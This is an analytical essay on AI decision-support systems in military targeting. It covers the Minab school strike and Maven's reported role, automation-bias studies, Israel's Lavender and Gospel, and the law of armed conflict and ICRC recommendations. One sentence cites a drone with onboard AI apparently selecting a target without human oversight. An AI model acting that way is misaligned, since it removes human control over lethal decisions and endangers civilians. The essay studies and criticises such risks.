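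The best-established cause is outdated data. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound. Satellite images show that it had separate entrances by early 2016 and a play area by 2017, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. US records still listed it as a military facility. According to Just Security, the core finding of the preliminary US inquiry was that target coding from the Defense Intelligence Agency was outdated.

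People had several chances to correct the record. An analyst noted the changes in 2019, but in a tool that had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Staff later reviewed the building more than once without updating its entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises reporting by the Los Angeles Times. Closer to the attack, the Pentagon's target-development platform repeatedly warned staff to re-verify old intelligence, but commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", according to CNN's sources, cited in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

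Reports conflict about the role AI played. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators were examining whether AI models or other data tools were to blame. It said that Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, worked with Maven to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets, but The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. A week after the Times story, Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, quoted former military officials who blamed the analysts who build target lists. The officials thought the compound had probably been on a list the US had compiled over decades.

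By the autumn, Bloomberg had a different account from people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. According to EconoTimes, they said that Maven had recommended the school site for the first day, and that some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, had trusted its recommendations too much. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, adds from the same investigation that some staff had expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, but it did not. Despite that title, the account lists reliance on AI as one of several failures. Another was that Central Command had cut its civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site.

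Most of this reporting is consistent with one sequence of events, in which human analysts left a wrong label in the database, Maven passed it on in a recommendation, and staff who trusted the recommendation did not catch it. Bloomberg's report that Maven raised no flag is harder to reconcile with CNN's report of repeated warnings, unless the warnings came from different software. The accounts also leave open whether Maven changed the outcome. If the compound was already on an old target list, officers might have attacked it anyway, but they would have had more time, because Maven cut work on proposed target lists from hours to minutes.

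Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said on 19 May that the investigation into the Iranian girls' school incident was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). The Pentagon had not published it by 23 October. Cooper has testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, but the US military has not formally accepted responsibility. Pentagon officials say that Maven does not select targets on its own and that commanders decide on every strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

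The UN mission examined the strike more than the software. According to Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, it rejected the idea that the missiles hit the school by accident during an attack on the base next door, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. These findings are compatible with a mislabelled target, because a missile can land exactly where planners aimed it and still hit a school that they had recorded as a naval facility.

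Minab is closer to a cascade than to a repeated error, because one false entry passed through several stages of planning and ended in one attack. But its cause, outdated target data, also existed elsewhere. The Decoder reports that at least two intelligence databases have never been linked to the official target database, and that some US target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old. Other buildings that changed use after analysts last updated their entries would carry the same risk. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). If one in a hundred of those 13,000 had a stale entry like the school's, 130 targets would have been mistaken. The Pentagon has not said how many mistaken targets there were.

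AI might also have prevented the strike. Albergotti argues that AI would be unlikely to make this error, because software could have compared old and new satellite images or found the school through an internet search. The US military seems to agree in part. After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes so that Maven can reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Maven still cannot correct the official databases, and if staff expect it to catch every outdated entry, they may look less carefully for the ones it misses.

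Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems used in Iran had largely worked as programmed and that the people using them may have been unable to keep up. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, said forces use such systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. If he is right, fixing the software's errors would not relieve the pressure on reviewers.

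### Evidence from other wars

The Norwegian Refugee Council, a humanitarian organisation, looked at whether such pressure is more widespread. Its report, *Speed, Scale and Disregard* (McAvoy, Rogers and Gillard, 2026), reviews patterns of civilian harm in Gaza, Iran, Lebanon, Sudan, Ukraine and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. It concludes that AI-assisted systems produce targets faster than people can validate them, which displaces safeguards needed to comply with international humanitarian law. This supports the premise that people cannot properly review so many targets, but it does not establish how often the recommendations are wrong or whether the errors share a cause.

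McAvoy and colleagues also give reasons not to attribute too much of the harm to AI. They found that drones, which are cheap and widely available, have become the largest cause of civilian deaths in several of these conflicts. Other causes include heavy explosives in populated areas, sieges, overly broad definitions of a military objective and, in many cases, deliberate attacks on civilians by armed forces. The report's foreword mentions at least one documented case in which a drone with onboard AI apparently selected a target without human oversight. That drone would have been acting as an autonomous weapon, so the case is weak evidence of how well people review a decision-support system's recommendations.

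## Whether human review and the law can limit the harm

Human review stops a repeated error only if reviewers keep rejecting the wrong recommendations it produces. The law of war requires attackers to check their targets, but it mostly applies to each attack separately.

### Why reviewers defer

Automation bias takes two forms. In an error of commission, a person follows a system's wrong advice, for instance by accepting that a farm truck is a rocket launcher. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no warning, as some US staff may have done at Minab when they expected Maven to flag old intelligence.

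Few experiments have tested this on military personnel. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 young, university-educated members of the public. The public sample came from an earlier experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received a suggestion, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters decided at random whether the suggestion was right.

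When the AI was wrong on the easier tasks, cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2% of the time. Both figures probably understate deference, because they seem to include people whose first answer already matched the wrong advice and so couldn't switch to it. The same problem probably inflates the finding that people failed to follow correct advice in about 45% of trials. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and AI training made the cadets more careful, but the cadets also took the test three years after the public, when AI tools were far more familiar.

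The cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when told the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and 4.6% when told testing was still under way. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust. But the description did not depend on whether a particular suggestion was right, so an official assurance can make people defer more even when the advice is wrong. The Israeli army's finding that Lavender was 90% accurate may have had this effect on officers.

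Targeting is harder than this experiment in at least one way, because the cadets could compare the aircraft with a printed guide, but membership of an armed group isn't visible in a photograph. Real systems may also be right more often, and Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varies. A reviewer who has seen 95 good recommendations may not look closely at the five bad ones, even if all five concern migrant workers with prepaid phones.

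Opacity further weakens the review. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, describes two ways for a reviewer to catch a false positive. The reviewer can look at some of the system's own data and judge whether the result seems right, but under time pressure nobody can retrace a score built from many signals, so this may come down to gut feeling. The reviewer can also apply information the system has not used. Lavender's reviewers did this when they checked that a target was male, but it had little effect.

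Regular use of AI can also weaken a reviewer's judgement. In *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?*, Dorsey (2025) warns that an initial ranking or casualty estimate can influence a commander even after new information contradicts it. Dorsey also fears that officers will lose skills they no longer practise, and cites a study in which doctors became worse at detecting cancer after working with AI support.

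People sometimes distrust machines too much. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Scepticism alone therefore does not protect civilians. Reviewers need time and independent evidence to tell good recommendations from bad ones.

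### Approval and control

Formal approval requires only that somebody says yes. Meaningful human control requires more, but people disagree about who must exercise it and when.

According to the ICRC, the person who decides on an attack must assess its lawfulness using all the information reasonably available, and must never rely on an AI output alone. By this standard, someone who approves an unexplained name in 20 seconds is not exercising control.

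The law professor Michael Schmitt says in *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024), an article for the website Articles of War, that criticism of the 20-second reviews isolates one step from the rest of the targeting process. The Israeli military says an analyst assesses the information, a more senior intelligence officer reviews the conclusion, and a planning cell that includes lawyers decides whether and how to attack. The Israeli academics Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan likewise call the tools "a very preliminary" part of targeting, according to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024). Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by The Washington Post, think the claim that operators had only seconds to decide was probably wrong.

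More review steps help only if somebody at a later step checks the target's identity again. A lawyer who asks how many bystanders a bomb might kill may accept that the man in the building is a fighter. Schmitt acknowledges having no first-hand knowledge of how Israel used the systems, and calls reports that analysts accepted outputs without further assessment "especially troubling". Schmitt also treats Lavender as a database with no predictive function, as the Israeli military describes it, but this is the main point in dispute.

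People exercise much of their control over autonomous weapons in advance, by limiting the types of target, the area and the duration of an operation. They may also be able to switch the weapon off. These measures suit decision support less well. A commander can already stop an attack by refusing to order it, so an off switch adds little. The software also influences operations much earlier. Blanchard and Bruun explain that an autonomous weapon operates only while forces carry out a mission, but decision-support tools can help to nominate and rank targets, plan the strike and assess the damage afterwards. Blanchard and Bruun therefore emphasise users' ability to challenge, correct or disregard the system's output.

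One machine can also fall into both categories. The US Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to fire, and an automatic mode, in which the system engages the target itself.

The ICRC wants new rules to restrict the number of attacks an autonomous weapon can make, and a similar limit would suit decision-support systems. Its recommendations on decision support, however, include no cap on the number of targets a system may propose or a person may approve. An officer who spends 20 seconds on each target could approve 1,440 in an eight-hour shift, compared with only eight if each took an hour. A cap would slow the spread of errors from an undiscovered flaw, though it would not make the software more accurate.

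### What the law requires of a flawed system

The main treaty on targeting is Additional Protocol I of 1977. The United States, Israel and Iran are not parties to it, but customary law still binds them. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful. Wolf thinks this rule is probably customary law in both international and civil wars.

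Wolf argues that the duty applies at every stage. Forces must take care when they decide who counts as a lawful target, choose a method, choose the features that will identify people, and classify and locate each person. Carefully verifying one building is worthless if the force then bombs another. NATO made this kind of mistake in 1999 when it bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, believing it was a different building.

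This reading fits systematic errors because they often begin before a reviewer sees any case. A force that chose prepaid phone use as a sign of enemy membership without testing whether it was a reliable one could breach its duty to verify, even if every reviewer worked carefully.

"Feasible" usually means practically possible, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. For Wolf, a precaution is feasible if its benefit to civilians outweighs the military disadvantage, such as a delay or a greater chance of missing real fighters. The first precaution is to measure the false-positive rate. Halving a rate of 20% would prevent 100 wrong identifications in every 1,000, while halving a rate of 1% would prevent five. How often the system is used should matter too, so repetition can strengthen the duty to correct a flaw. A week's delay to repair a model might be too long if it would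 prevent one mistaken attack, but not if it would prevent 50.

Article 50 requires that a person be presumed a civilian in case of doubt, but it sets no percentage for that doubt. Schmitt describes the general test as whether there are reasonable grounds to believe that the target is lawful. Since 2023, the Pentagon's law-of-war manual has instructed commanders to presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

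An average error rate can hide the cases where doubt is greatest. Suppose a system flags 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly. It flags 160 of the 1,000 mainly because of a phone that a militant once used, and 80 of those 160 are civilians. The chance of error is then one in two for this group but only about one in 40 for everyone else. The overall rate might give an officer little reason for doubt, so the officer needs to know about the phones to recognize that a phone-based flag is very weak evidence.

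Article 57 also requires constant care to spare civilians throughout military operations, not only during attacks. Dorsey argues that armed forces should compare the harm they expected with the harm they caused and use the results in later decisions. Constant care is therefore the most natural legal basis for a duty to look for repeated errors, but lawyers disagree about how much it requires beyond the specific precautions the article lists.

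Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The ICRC says this covers decision-support systems that form part of a weapon or influence how forces use one, and that reviewers must consider automation bias as well as the software. A review could keep a dangerous design from reaching any unit. But states review their own systems, usually in secret, and a review before a war may miss errors that appear only when civilians start to flee. Lawyers also disagree about whether states outside the treaty must conduct these reviews.

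### Many reasonable mistakes

A commander who attacks a civilian by mistake does not necessarily break the law. Legality depends on what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time, not on the results alone. Nasu (2025) argues in *The Rule of Law in Armed Conflict* that the destruction of civilian housing does not always show that an attack was indiscriminate or that the attacker failed to take feasible precautions.

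If a force makes 1,000 attacks and each target has a 95% chance of being a fighter, it should expect to attack about 50 civilians by mistake. The law sets no clear threshold for certainty, but if 95% is enough, each commander could still have acted reasonably. The proportionality rule does little to limit these mistakes because it weighs expected civilian harm against military advantage separately for each attack, so the first 1,000 attacks would not make the next one disproportionate.

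A shared error can also distort the proportionality assessment. If software estimates civilian numbers from an old census, it may understate the expected deaths in every strike on a district that has since filled with displaced families, and each commander would weigh the wrong number in good faith.

Dorsey thinks such numbers already have too much influence. In the Vietnam War, the US Hamlet Evaluation System scored the government's control of villages, but subjective and manipulated data undermined the results. US forces later used casualty cut-offs, which required a commander to seek higher approval if a strike would kill more than a set number of civilians. The cut-offs determined who had to approve a strike, not whether it was lawful, but Dorsey argues they can also shape what commanders consider acceptable.

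According to the Asser Institute (2023), Taylor Woodcock concluded in *Global Society* that decision-support systems could not make the value judgements that proportionality requires. AI has improved a great deal since then, so an argument based on what it cannot do may not last. The legal argument is more durable, because the law makes people responsible for these judgements however capable the software becomes.

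No rule in Additional Protocol I limits the total civilian harm from separate lawful attacks, but the law can still restrict the use of a flawed system to select targets. Wolf argues that using a method with an extremely high false-positive rate may amount to an indiscriminate attack if human reviewers do not correct the errors. At lower error rates, the duty to verify targets governs whether the force should have tested the system, raised its threshold or chosen another method.

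### When commanders know of the pattern

Commanders who know about a pattern of errors have less excuse for repeating it. Once they learn that second-hand phones cause false identifications, they have a specific reason to doubt identifications based on phones that may have changed hands, and checking who now owns the phone becomes an obvious precaution. If they keep approving such targets without that check, they cannot plausibly call the errors unforeseen.

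A committee that advised the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal said that a commander must set up an effective system to collect and evaluate intelligence on potential targets. A force that never examines its results may therefore fail in its duties even if nobody in charge knows about a systematic error in its targeting.

However, knowledge can be spread among different people. At Minab, an analyst had noticed the changes to the school site years earlier, but the information never reached the commanders. The state remains responsible for how its forces organise intelligence, even though an officer may be blameless for a record that someone else failed to update. Schmitt notes that a state can be responsible even when members of its armed forces exceed their authority.

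Individual criminal guilt is harder to establish. The war crime of attacking civilians generally requires intent. Some judges have accepted recklessness, but a commander's carelessness is not enough, even though it can put the state in breach of its duty to take precautions. Criminal trials are therefore an unreliable way to stop a repeated error, particularly when the evidence consists of classified software records.

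### The case for using AI to protect civilians

Schmitt argues that systems such as Gospel and Lavender can help forces obey the law. Overlooked or misdirected intelligence contributes to targeting errors, and software can find records that an overworked analyst would miss. It can also update information faster and show which part of a building the enemy is using, so that planners can choose a smaller weapon. Schmitt considers it arguable that failing to use such a system could sometimes breach the duty to take precautions. Wolf likewise sees no inherent reason why AI should produce more false positives than people.

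These benefits depend on what a force does with the staff time it saves. According to research that Kahn and colleagues cite, a US Army corps using Maven needed 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the Iraq war. If even 100 of the people no longer needed for routine work had checked for civilians, the technology could have made attacks much safer. A force can instead use that time to attack more targets. RUSI judged that Israel's use of AI in Gaza had been more about speed than accuracy.

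The case is more convincing for tools that forces build specifically to protect civilians. The ICRC recommends investing in data on where civilians are and how they may react to military operations. An error in such a tool can still harm people, for instance if it shows an occupied street as empty. But if a tool can only add warnings and never clear a target for attack, its errors would mostly cause unnecessary delays, provided that staff do not treat the absence of a warning as proof of safety.

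### What the ICRC's recommendations would catch

The ICRC attached 16 preliminary recommendations on decision-support systems to its 2025 submission to the UN. The table applies six of them to the kinds of flaws found in Gaza and Iran or in the hypothetical examples.

| Recommendation | What it could catch | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Test in realistic conditions, including civilian behaviour | Farm trucks that resemble rocket launchers | False suspicions of secret membership, where testers lack reliable answers |
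| Re-test after changes to the system or its use, or after poor results | A fault that an update introduces | A change in civilian behaviour that nobody notices |
| Let users understand and challenge outputs | An exam list that the system mistakes for a list of militants | A plausible pattern that is wrong for a whole group |
| Check outputs against all reasonably available sources | A phone with a new owner | An outdated record that other sources repeat |
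| Restrict systems to uses that have passed testing and review | A model that a force moves to an unfamiliar conflict | A hidden flaw within an approved use |
| Review results after use, and suspend unreliable systems | The same mistake across several attacks | Civilian deaths that the force records as militant deaths |

After-action review is the most useful of these for finding an unknown repeated error, because it can compare many attacks. But it works only if reviewers learn who was actually killed, which is often difficult during a war. The ICRC wants forces to be able to suspend a system until they have modified, re-tested and re-reviewed it.

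Reviewers also need to sort the results by the right categories. The ICRC recommends data broken down by sex, age and disability where feasible, which could reveal that a system fails to detect wheelchair users. It might not reveal a problem with second-hand phones, which affects people of many kinds, so reviewers would need to compare errors by type of evidence as well.

The ICRC also urges "tactical patience", which may mean slowing some decisions to leave time for thought. This would help a reviewer who has independent information, but one who has only the same flawed record would just take longer to approve it.

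The ICRC says that decision-support systems must never form part of nuclear command and control, or feed recommendations directly into weapons that attack people autonomously. Its recommendations would leave most other uses open to states that follow the safeguards, and none of them is binding in itself.

### The UN discussion

Governments have spent much longer discussing autonomous weapons than AI decision support. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, observe that decision support has received comparatively little attention, and Dorsey wrote in December 2025 that it had no comparable forum for regulation. The UN expert group on autonomous weapons included measures against automation bias in a provisional text in May 2025, but its mandate concerns weapons, not decision support. A separate US-led political declaration, which nearly 60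 countries had endorsed by October 2024, calls for training against automation bias in military AI more generally, but it is not a treaty.

Blanchard and Bruun say states could add decision support to the talks on autonomous weapons, create a separate process for it, or take no specific approach. Adding it to the talks would use existing expertise but could complicate negotiations that are already slow. A separate process could focus on matters such as reviewer workload and contestable outputs but would take time to set up. They consider any of the three options justifiable and say the choice depends on political appetite.

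The ICRC renewed its call for a treaty on autonomous weapons in August 2026, but its demands on decision support remain less definite. Its 2025 submission allowed for new legal instruments "where necessary". Gisel has since proposed limits on systems that take people out of the chain leading to a strike, but these would not clearly cover a system whose recommendations a person still approves, however quickly.
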